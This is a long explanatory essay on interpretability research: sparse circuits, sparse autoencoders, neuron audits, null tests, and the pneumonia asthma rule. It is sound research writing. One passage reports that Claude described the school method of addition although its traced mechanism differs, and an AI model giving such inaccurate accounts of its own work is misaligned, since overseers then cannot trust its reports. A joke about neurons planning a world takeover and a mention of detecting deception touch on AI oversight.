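Méloux and colleagues raise a harder problem: they found conflicting explanations of the same network, all at the same level. In their experiments with small logic tasks, no network had exactly one interpretation as a set of logic gates. They also trained a somewhat larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and in its last few layers alone they found 3,209 sub-networks that could each reproduce what those layers did. Looking for the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

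An explanation can pass such tests and still be false. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* applies a popular tracing tool to a toy network whose mechanism the researchers already knew. The tool can represent a computation with several sequential steps as a sum of one-step computations, which matches the network's behavior but gets the mechanism wrong.

The possibility that several explanations fit the same network is less of a problem for Nanda's account, because it had to pass harder tests. An explanation of exclusive-or has to fit only four cases, with some noise added, whereas Nanda's account had to fit 1.4 million scores with five adjustable strengths. It would be surprising if a very different explanation fit both the scores and the ablation results as well, though nobody has listed all the alternatives and checked.

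Méloux and colleagues compare multiple explanations of a network to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different basic quantities but give identical predictions, so physicists can use whichever is more convenient. Two explanations of a network, however, may agree only on the inputs that someone has tried. The counting and difference networks, for example, agreed on exclusive-or but differed when both inputs were ½. In such cases it matters which explanation is right, and researchers can find out by testing an input on which the two disagree.

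### Networks built to be taken apart

Ordinary networks are hard to dissect partly because each unit connects to thousands of others and takes part in many tasks at once. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this during training. They trained transformers to predict the next piece of text in Python programs, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models.

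The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one, the model had to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that had opened it. For each task, they used another procedure to search for the network circuit, the smallest part of the model that could still do the task well. The procedure froze the rest of the model at average values, so that it could not carry information about the particular input. At the same level of task performance, the network circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

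The one that closes quotations has 12 parts and 9 connections, few enough to follow from input to output:

1. When the model reads an opening quotation mark, one unit in the first layer becomes active whichever kind it is. This unit detects quotation marks.
2. A second unit in the same layer is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. When the text reaches the point where the quotation should end, an attention head in a later layer uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second unit's signal from there.
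4. If the copied signal is positive, the model writes a double mark, and if it is negative, a single one.

Gao and colleagues tested such circuits in two ways. The model could still do the task when they froze everything except the parts they had identified, so those parts were sufficient. They were also necessary, because performance collapsed when only they were frozen. But testing the parts on one task does not show everything they do. The main components in the quotation example have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them.

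### Predicting a failure

The researchers' second example is better evidence of understanding, because they used their explanation to predict the model's mistakes. The task was to decide whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether it sits inside another list. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and uses the average as a measure of nesting depth. A second head checks whether that average is above a threshold.

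Averaging is an unreliable way to count opening brackets because the average falls as the list gets longer. Suppose one opening bracket in 10 symbols gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, with the threshold in between. If a list with two opening brackets runs to 40 symbols, the average drops to 0.05, and the model will close it with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the complete model did make it on long lists. They also predicted that extra opening brackets in a comment before a simple list would raise the average, and adding them made the model write two closing brackets where one was right.

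Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. So the researchers learned how an opaque model would fail by studying one they could read. The programmers' tests described earlier could also have found this fault, but only if someone had thought to try long nested lists.

### Doubts about the pruned parts

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduces the main results and presents evidence that the extracted circuits do not reflect what the models compute. This can happen because the pruning procedure searches for a small set of parts that scores well on the task, and that set may do the task differently from the complete model, much as GenProg's empty list passed its tests without sorting anything. Gao and colleagues accept that freezing parts at their average is an imperfect check and that full confidence would require a stricter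 one.

The bracket example is less open to this objection than the others because its predictions came true in the complete model. When a circuit has passed only the freezing tests, Drori's doubts are a good reason to wait until predictions based on it have also come true in the complete model.

### The price of sparsity

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of comparable ability. For a given model size, setting more weights to zero makes a model easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both counts, but the researchers had trouble keeping models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights interpretable.

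In a summary posted under the paper's title, Gao (leogao, 2025) says it is unlikely that anyone will ever use the method to train the most capable models directly. He hopes instead to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and to learn from it how such systems think in general.

The team also tried to connect sparse models to ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a finished ordinary model, and trained "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's terms. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and passed the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These are preliminary results on two tasks that researchers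 already understood.

### One weight at a time

Gao and colleagues chose their tasks first, then looked for the parts responsible. A circuit found this way can leave out most of what its parts do outside the task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) started from single weights instead and asked whether a short rule could describe when each one matters, across all the text a model normally handles.

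Their software sets one weight to zero and records the places in the text where the model's predictions change most. From those places, a language model generates up to 100 rules, each a short piece of Python. To score a rule, the software restores the weight only where the rule applies. If removing the weight everywhere raises the model's error by 10 units, and restoring it where the rule applies reduces that increase to 1, the rule recovers 90 per cent of the effect. A rule passes if restoring the weight where it applies recovers at least 75 per cent of the effect and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25 per cent. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text, since a rule that always applied would recover the whole effect.

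One weight in OpenAI's sparse model, for example, matters when the current word is "import" or "from", which Python programmers use to load other code. A unit in the same model that seems simply to detect numbers has nine nonzero incoming weights. The rules for some of these weights pick out one-digit numbers, while others pick out numbers with two or three digits.

By Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's strictest measure, which requires a rule to work reliably on ten fresh samples of text, 15.0 per cent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model passed. In a sparse model that Drori had trained on simple stories, 9.6 per cent passed, compared with 1.5 per cent in an ordinary model of the same design and 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, another small ordinary model. The exact percentages mean little, because changing the language model that wrote the rules shifted the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage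 points on a more lenient measure. The sparse models had higher pass rates than the ordinary ones whichever language model wrote the rules.

They conclude that most weights in the sparse models have an explanation, but they count weights that are zero, which need no explanation. At least 85 per cent of the weights that do something failed the strict test. Some of these may have a simple role that the rules could not express, because the rules can refer only to nearby symbols and not to meanings, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. A rule that passes describes when a weight matters, but not what it contributes to the computation. The low rates for ordinary models do not contradict Cammarata's estimate that most neurons in a large model have one main function, because a neuron can have a simple role even if none of its weights does.

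### From one task to a whole model

Training produced the rotation method in the addition network and the averaging method in the bracket counter without anyone choosing them. People still recovered both methods well enough to explain a puzzling jump in one network and predict mistakes in the other. Systems produced by a search can therefore be understood in some cases. Thompson's circuit is a poor guide to what is possible with networks that consist entirely of numbers, because its last unexplained step lay in the physics of a particular chip.

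These networks were favourable cases, however. Addition has a mathematical theory, so Nanda and colleagues could recognise the trigonometric identities. They could also check every possible input. Even so, they say the analysis took a great deal of manual effort. The OpenAI team picked three tasks because they looked simple, and working out the circuit for each by hand took about a day. OpenAI admitted that large parts of even these small models remained uninterpreted.

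A language model also has to do many kinds of task, and some of its most important behaviour may not reduce to a choice between two symbols. Commenting on leogao's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the parts that hold a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve much more than two neurons and a pair of attention channels. Software could do much of the work, as it did for Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, and what remained would mostly be computation.

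Automation would not help if a network has no simple explanation. Gao and colleagues think more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". The lopsided exclusive-or network may be a small example.

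## How much of a large network can be explained

GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 hidden units, usually called neurons, and it is tiny by the standards of 2026. An obvious first step in explaining such a network is to find out what each neuron responds to. Some neurons, called polysemantic neurons, seem to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known one, in Google's image-recognition network InceptionV1, becomes active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons are polysemantic, a list of what each one responds to won't explain much.

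### Superposition

For several years, the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons was superposition. On this hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern of activity across several neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts.

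One way to fit five concepts into two neurons is to treat the neurons' activities as coordinates and space the concepts evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. The next layer computes how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each neuron's activity by the concept's coordinate for that neuron and adding the two products.

| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B | Score when only "dog" is present | Score when "dog" and "heart" are both present |
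|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| River | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Tuesday | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only "dog" is present, it gets the highest score, and the next layer can filter out anything below, say, 0.5. When "dog" and "heart" are both present, their patterns add up to 0.19 on neuron A and 0.59 on neuron B. "Apple" then gets the highest score, even though it is absent.

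So the scheme works only if concepts that interfere with one another rarely occur together. This is usually true in ordinary text, since a sentence involves only a handful of the many thousands of concepts a model represents. Larger networks also have much more room, because two random directions among a thousand neurons are almost always close to perpendicular. A thousand neurons can therefore represent far more than a thousand concepts with little interference.

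Neuron A responds to dogs, apples and Tuesdays, so someone who studied it alone might conclude that it makes no sense. Polysemantic neurons like this one don't prove that a network uses superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two as the same. A network with two neurons and two concepts could spread each concept evenly across both neurons. Both neurons would then be polysemantic, even though the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

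### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions, researchers need a way to find the directions without knowing in advance what the concepts are. They train a second network for this, called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the activity of one layer of the model, a list of numbers *x*, and computes

*f* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Vf* + *c*

Here *f* is a list of features, usually many times longer than *x*, and *x̂* is an attempt to rebuild *x* from those features. Training adjusts the weights *W* and *V* and the constants *b* and *c* to make this total as small as possible:

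(squared difference between *x* and *x̂*) + λ × (sum of the features in *f*)

The first term penalises a bad copy, and the second penalises using many features at once. The researchers choose λ to set the balance between them.

In the two-neuron example, "dog" on its own produces the activity (1, 0). The autoencoder could rebuild this with a "dog" feature at strength 1, or with "apple" and "Tuesday" at 1.62 each, because their values on neuron B cancel. The strengths sum to 1 in the first case and 3.24 in the second, so training favours the "dog" feature. But the same preference for a smaller sum gives the wrong answer when "dog" and "heart" occur together. The autoencoder can rebuild that activity perfectly with "apple" at 0.62, whereas the strengths of the correct features sum to 2. No method that uses only these two neurons could distinguish the two cases, because "dog" with "heart" produces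 exactly the same activity as a faint "apple".

A person or another model names each of the autoencoder's features by reading the passages that make that feature most active and guessing what they have in common. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic tried this on a one-layer model with 512 neurons and found features that were much easier to name than the neurons.

The next year they applied the method to Claude Sonnet, a commercial model. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reports that they found millions of features, for things as different as San Francisco, the chemist Rosalind Franklin, immunology and function calls in code. Features close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge included ones for Alcatraz and the 1906 earthquake. When the researchers turned a feature up or down, Claude's answers changed. But they had no estimate of how many features there were,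 and did not know how they would tell when they had found them all. They thought finding them all might take more computation than training the model had.

Enthusiasm had faded by 2025. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a later post on the same blog, describes what went wrong. Different teams mapped the same model and got different features. Features that had looked precise turned out to be vague. One labelled "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring passage, or to text with no visible connection to religion. The maps also did poorly on practical tasks such as detecting lies, where simpler methods usually worked at least as well.

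### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A feature's name describes when the feature is active, but not what the model does with it. In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which they followed features through the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku to see how some activate others. They got the features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and checked some of the connections by changing features in the model itself.

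One of their examples is the sum 36 + 59, which Claude does along two paths at once:

1. One path handles rough size. Features for a number in the region of 36 and a number in the region of 60 activate a feature for sums close to 92.
2. Another path handles the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5.
3. Later features combine the two. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so Claude answers 95.

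When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but it does not match the paths they had traced. This is probably because Claude learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to add by predicting the answers to sums. Nothing in training required its explanation to match its method. A model's description of its own mechanism is therefore poor evidence of that mechanism, at least for steps it does without writing anything down.

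Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, so their examples make the method seem to work more often than it does. Even when it succeeds, the trace captures only part of what the model does, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours to work through. The cross-layer transcoder can also misrepresent a computation that takes several steps, as it did for the toy network with a known mechanism.

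Other models may add differently. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) mentions that another group found 28 neurons that add in base 10, all in a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with public weights. However, the two groups may be describing different parts of similar processes.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed the neurons themselves were unreadable. On 15 October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this belief was mostly wrong. He had helped create that belief as a co-author of the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous.

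Cammarata looked again at the images that activate that neuron and decided that their common feature was a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car comes to a point when seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, and rounded shapes lower its activity. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

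This is a better explanation than "cats and cars" because it predicts how the neuron will respond to things that are neither, but it does not make the earlier observation false. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, an aggregator's summary of the news coverage, says Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

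He also explains why one neuron can seem to do several jobs. His explanation is that a neuron learns one thing and then branches out into related things during training, which he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, another neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to apparent gibberish from web addresses and to some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found words with "pr" in them.

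His evidence from image networks is stronger than these anecdotes. When he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He has since retrained the network at the same size and on the same images, with design changes that other engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and says that neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. This counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces networks to combine unrelated concepts, because the small versions should then have done so the most.

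*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports contrary evidence from AlexNet, an older image network. It compares the network's neurons with its principal components, the directions in which its activity varies most. The most important components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons did, and people in a user study found the components easier to interpret. AlexNet lacks the design changes that Cammarata credits, so both results could be right.

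### What the 90 per cent counts

Cammarata's audits of Qwen3-32B found no single main job for about 10 per cent of neuron poles. He estimates that roughly 7 per cent have two related jobs and that 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

He counts poles rather than neurons, which affects the result because a neuron's positive and negative activity can mean different things. A neuron that went positive for ships and negative for recipes would count as two successes, because each pole has one job, but someone who counted whole neurons might call it polysemantic. If 90 per cent of poles were clear and the unclear ones were scattered at random, about 81 per cent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have two clear poles.

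Cammarata contrasts this with a project he started at OpenAI. In 2023, that project found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. It studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and used a very different test. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and software checked how well the explanation predicted the neuron's activity. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanation captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. That is also 1.7 per cent, so it is almost certainly the result Cammarata cites.

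The same neuron can fail the 2023 test and pass the 2026 one. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. The neuron has one main function, but the label "the Titanic" doesn't predict its weak activity. If weak activity accounts for most of the variation, the label explains less than half of it. The 2023 test also depended on GPT-4 finding the right explanation, so a neuron may have scored low because GPT-4 failed to find it.

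The closest to a fair comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata used modern tools to re-examine the model, and judged that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had just one main meaning. Chance could shift the result for a sample of that size by about 4 percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the difference from 1.7 per cent. Most of the increase therefore comes from the change in tools and in the standard of success, not from newer models being easier to understand.

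Anthropic had already shown that how much of a network can be explained depends on the standard for an explanation and on the network's design. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of that research, reports that people could quickly think of a clear hypothesis for 35 per cent of neurons in an ordinary transformer, and for 60 per cent after a change to how the neurons respond. The change may also have made other features harder to find.

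| Estimate | Network | What counted as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's SoLU study | Ordinary transformer | A person quickly finds a clear hypothesis for the neuron | 35% |
| Anthropic's SoLU study | Redesigned transformer | The same | 60% |
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | GPT-4's explanation captures over half of the variation in activity | 1.7% |
| Cammarata | GPT-2 XL, 500 neurons | The neuron has one main meaning | about 70% |
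| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | The pole has one main job | about 90% |

Cammarata says that the share depends on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as "one thing", and that nobody should rely on the number too much. He included it because early readers wanted at least a rough figure.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him. It is hard to say who is right about any single neuron, because Cammarata sometimes describes the shared meaning very abstractly. He says one neuron, for example, tracks the righteous feeling of having bought something cheap that works better than the expensive version. Such a long, specific label may be exactly right, but a determined reader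 can also invent a similar one for a random set of passages. A fairer test would be to give labellers real and shuffled sets of passages without telling them which are which, then have them predict what else activates each neuron.

In February 2026 Goodfire, which employs Cammarata, announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), whose headline gives a different amount from its text. According to the same article, Goodfire believes that society is "flying blind" because most AI companies build their models as black boxes. A finding that such models are easy to interpret would make Goodfire's product more attractive, which is a reason to wait for other groups to repeat the audit. Anyone can check the audit because the weights of Qwen3-32B are public.

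### How many neurons a model uses at once

Even if most neurons have clear meanings, a model might use too many at once for anyone to follow. Curt Tigges, another Goodfire researcher, and several co-authors tested this possibility in "Neurons as an Interpretable Basis" (November 2026), a technical companion to the essay. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) summarises their test and extends it to 23 models.

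Tigges and colleagues ran the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on ordinary text. For each token (a word or piece of a word), they kept the most strongly activated neurons in each layer, set the rest to zero, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. One further expert processes every token, and they left it unchanged. When they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or about 7.8 per cent, the prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent.

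The LessWrong post instead fixed the permitted rise in error at 2.9 per cent and measured what share of its neurons each model had to keep. In all four families of ordinary models that it tested, larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The increase was roughly sixfold in the Qwen3 family and only 1.4-fold in the Granite family, whose models are closer in size.

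A person reading one label a second would need more than three days without a break to get through the 286,000 labels for a single token. Software could read them, but people would still have to reduce the result to something they could follow.

The post also finds that the Goodfire figure of 7.8 per cent is too low. Once the expert that processes every token is counted, the companion paper's rule keeps about 18 per cent of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's active neurons. A better way of choosing which neurons to keep reduces this to 12 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens.

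This was the group's first post on the forum, and it had no comments when it appeared, so nobody had publicly checked the numbers. The post also tests something different from the 90 per cent claim, because a model could need 286,000 neurons for each token even if every one had a clear meaning. The group says it will test the labels next.

### From labels to predictions

The researchers could predict the mistakes OpenAI's sparse model makes on long lists only because they knew about the averaging in its bracket-counting attention head. The label "measures nesting depth" would have been accurate for that head, but it would have left out the averaging.

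Nanda also worries that neurons could do something together that they don't do individually. His joking example, reported by Hindustan Times, is a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and nobody could check what every pair does together, let alone every group of six.

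Some groups of neurons have a job that researchers can state and test. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* looks for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B. Software ran ten million prompts through the model, recorded which neurons influenced each prediction, and linked neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions. One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel.

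To test this group, the researchers interfered with the model and measured how far its odds for the next word moved, using a standard quantity called KL divergence, which is 0 if the odds don't change. Removing the six neurons in prompts with "an" gave a median divergence of 4.99. If the intact model were certain of a word, a divergence of that size would mean that the altered model gave the word less than a 1 per cent chance. The researchers then kept the six, along with four neurons that are always active, and removed all the others in the same six layers. The median divergence was only 0.053, which would leave such a word with a chance of about 95 per cent. So the group is necessary for this job and, within those layers, nearly sufficient. But choosing a word that starts with a vowel is a very small part of what a language model does, and the rest of the model was still needed to determine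 which words would make sense.

Tests that look only for correlations give a less clear answer. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an earlier claim that a few neurons detect when a model is making things up. The selected neurons detected this in both models tested. But of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma 3 4B, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons that the method had not selected, and repeating the selection on resampled data gave a moderately different set. "Hallucination neuron" may therefore accurately describe when these neurons are active, but the model may have many others like them, and switching off the selected few may not stop it from making things up.

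When researchers disable an important part of a network, other parts sometimes compensate, so the output hardly changes and the disabled part seems to do little. Interpretability researchers call this the hydra effect.

In a July 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, from Anthropic's interpretability team, the author wrote that a year earlier they would have named superposition as the most important open problem, perhaps followed by how to get from understandable pieces to an understanding of the whole model. After the progress with sparse autoencoders, the author thought it was time to ask what obstacles remained. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, who leads this research at Anthropic, as raising the possibility that much of a network is "effectively unobservable dark matter".

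Cammarata suggests that explaining an entire model may be easier than extracting one vague concept, such as deception, from a mass of unexplained neurons. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece placed limits where the others can go. He calls the strongest version of this idea highly speculative. So far the approach has worked for networks as small as InceptionV1, which he says he mostly understands. No one has a complete map of a large language model's neurons, so no one has yet used one to predict how such a model would behave in a new situation.

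### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity matched the emotional scenes. The analysis had compared so many spots that some were bound to match by chance.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues argue that research on neural networks has the same weakness. They took BERT, an early language model, and replaced all its weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned. They then ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for signs that it distinguished praise from criticism. Several patterns in its activity correlated with the reviewers' opinions at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A probe, a simple classifier trained on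 a network's internal activity, also predicted those opinions better than guessing would.

The correlations are easy to deal with. If someone tests a thousand patterns at the 5 per cent level, about fifty will pass by luck, and a standard correction removes them. The probe's success is harder to deal with because it may not be luck. A random network scrambles its input without destroying the information in it, so a classifier trained on the network's activity can still learn that "awful" appears in bad reviews. The probe's success shows that the activity contains this information, but more evidence is needed to claim that the network computed or uses it.

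Méloux and colleagues collect similar results for most of the field's methods. Maps of which pixels mattered to an image network can look just as plausible after someone randomises its weights. Sparse autoencoders find features that seem interpretable in untrained transformers. One proposed reason is that the text already contains overlapping patterns, which a random network largely preserves. In tiny networks, and with some more flexible methods, researchers have even found explanations of random networks that pass causal tests based on interventions.

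Some features in a trained model clearly come from what the model has learned, and amplifying one in Claude changed what Claude wrote. But a sensible label is weak evidence that training produced a feature, because untrained networks also yield features with sensible labels.

Researchers can check for this with a null test. They run the whole analysis on both the trained network and copies with randomised weights, and accept the finding only if the trained network does clearly better. This need not take much computation. With 20 randomised copies, the chance that the trained network beats them all by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent. For probes, Méloux and colleagues found that such a test eliminated some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

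A null test rules out only explanations that would also fit a network with no mechanism. Conflicting explanations of a trained network can all pass it, as they did for the small networks that learned exclusive-or. When the evidence fits more than one explanation, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all of them and to state the assumptions behind their claim.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

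Another test of an explanation is whether people can learn something from it. Goodfire says it found a new class of biological signs of Alzheimer's disease by interpreting a model trained on chemical marks on DNA, a claim SVDaily repeats. An experiment with chess players tested directly whether people can learn what a network has learned.

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues describe in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) how they looked inside its network for ideas that human players don't already have. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activity, as sparse autoencoders do, but found it in another way:

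1. They took positions in which AlphaZero had considered a good continuation and a clearly worse one, and searched for a direction that separated the two.
2. They kept a concept only if it was teachable. A weaker version of AlphaZero studied positions that illustrated the concept, and had to get better at choosing the stronger version's moves in other positions of the same kind.
3. They also checked that the concept was new, by testing whether it fitted the activity from AlphaZero's own games better than the activity from games between people.

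Four grandmasters then each solved a set of puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved a second set based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the second set than in the first.

The study had four players and no comparison group, so the result is suggestive at best. The players might have improved because they had warmed up or because any strong program's solutions would have helped them. The check with the weaker program is better evidence that the directions carry chess knowledge, because the researchers could compare it with training on other positions.

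The researchers used the direction in the network to choose example positions to show the grandmasters, who drew their own conclusions about the plans behind the moves. The researchers never had to put the concepts into words. Afterwards, the grandmasters could find more of AlphaZero's moves, but neither they nor the researchers could say how its network arrives at them.

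## Tests of whether looking inside finds problems

Many people who want to understand AI systems hope that looking inside them will reveal dangerous faults that ordinary testing misses. Looking inside did reveal such a fault in a mid-1990s pneumonia study, which used models far simpler than today's language models.

### The asthma rule

Several institutions were comparing ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Home treatment costs less and is safer for those patients, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

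*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project rejected its most accurate models, which were neural networks, and used logistic regression, a simple method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. Accuracy here means how often a model rated a patient who died at higher risk than one who survived. On one set of records, the neural networks scored 86 per cent and logistic regression 77 per cent. On a second set, the gap was only about 2 points.

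The reason came from another method, which was less accurate than the networks but learned rules that anyone could read. One of these rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-person account of the project, describes how the researchers took the rule to the doctors at their next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, but they thought the pattern in the data was probably real.

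The pattern was real because of how hospitals treated these patients. Someone with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Suppose 20 in every 100 of them would die at home and intensive care reduces this to 5. The records would show only the 5, well below the overall death rate of about 11 in 100, so a model trained on them would learn that asthma lowers the risk of death.

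Testing the networks on fresh records would not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatic patients in those records had received intensive care too. A network that rated these patients as low-risk would have scored better than one that didn't. The score measured how well a model predicted what happened to patients under the usual care, but the hospitals needed to know what would happen to a patient they sent home.

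The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They could have removed it, for instance by retraining the networks without the asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what other patterns needed removing. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, in which case a network might have learned to send them home. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could find the model's weight for asthma and change its sign.

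Their worry was reasonable. For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 patients and fitted a newer kind of readable model. It adds up scores from one graph for each fact about the patient and a few more graphs for pairs of facts. In this model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, and the researchers suspected the same cause. The new model picked the right patient 85.8 per cent of the time, compared with 84.3 per cent for logistic regression on the same records, so they had not given up accuracy to get a model they could read.

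Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) points out in a talk that the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer and needs repair only if doctors will use it to decide on treatment.

The case is good evidence that a readable model can reveal a problem that accuracy scores don't show, but nobody looked inside the neural networks. The researchers read one model and inferred what the others had learned from the same data. They could also have found the asthma pattern by testing a network's behaviour, running each patient's record with and without asthma and comparing the two risks, but they would have had to think of asthma first. With the readable model, they could see the rule without already suspecting it. The doctors recognised the rule as dangerous because it contradicted what they knew, and they might well have accepted a false rule that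 sounded plausible.

### People who can see how a model works

The researchers in the pneumonia study examined a whole model for weaknesses, but most people who use a model see one case at a time and have to decide whether to believe its answer. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online to test whether a transparent model helps with that decision.

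Participants estimated the prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat and the same predicted price, but only some saw how the model calculated it. The simpler of two versions of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then applied a fixed adjustment.

Participants saw ten ordinary flats, then two odd ones. The odder one was an invented flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula adds $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms regardless of how few people live there, so its predicted price was much too high. A participant who noticed this should have given a far lower estimate.

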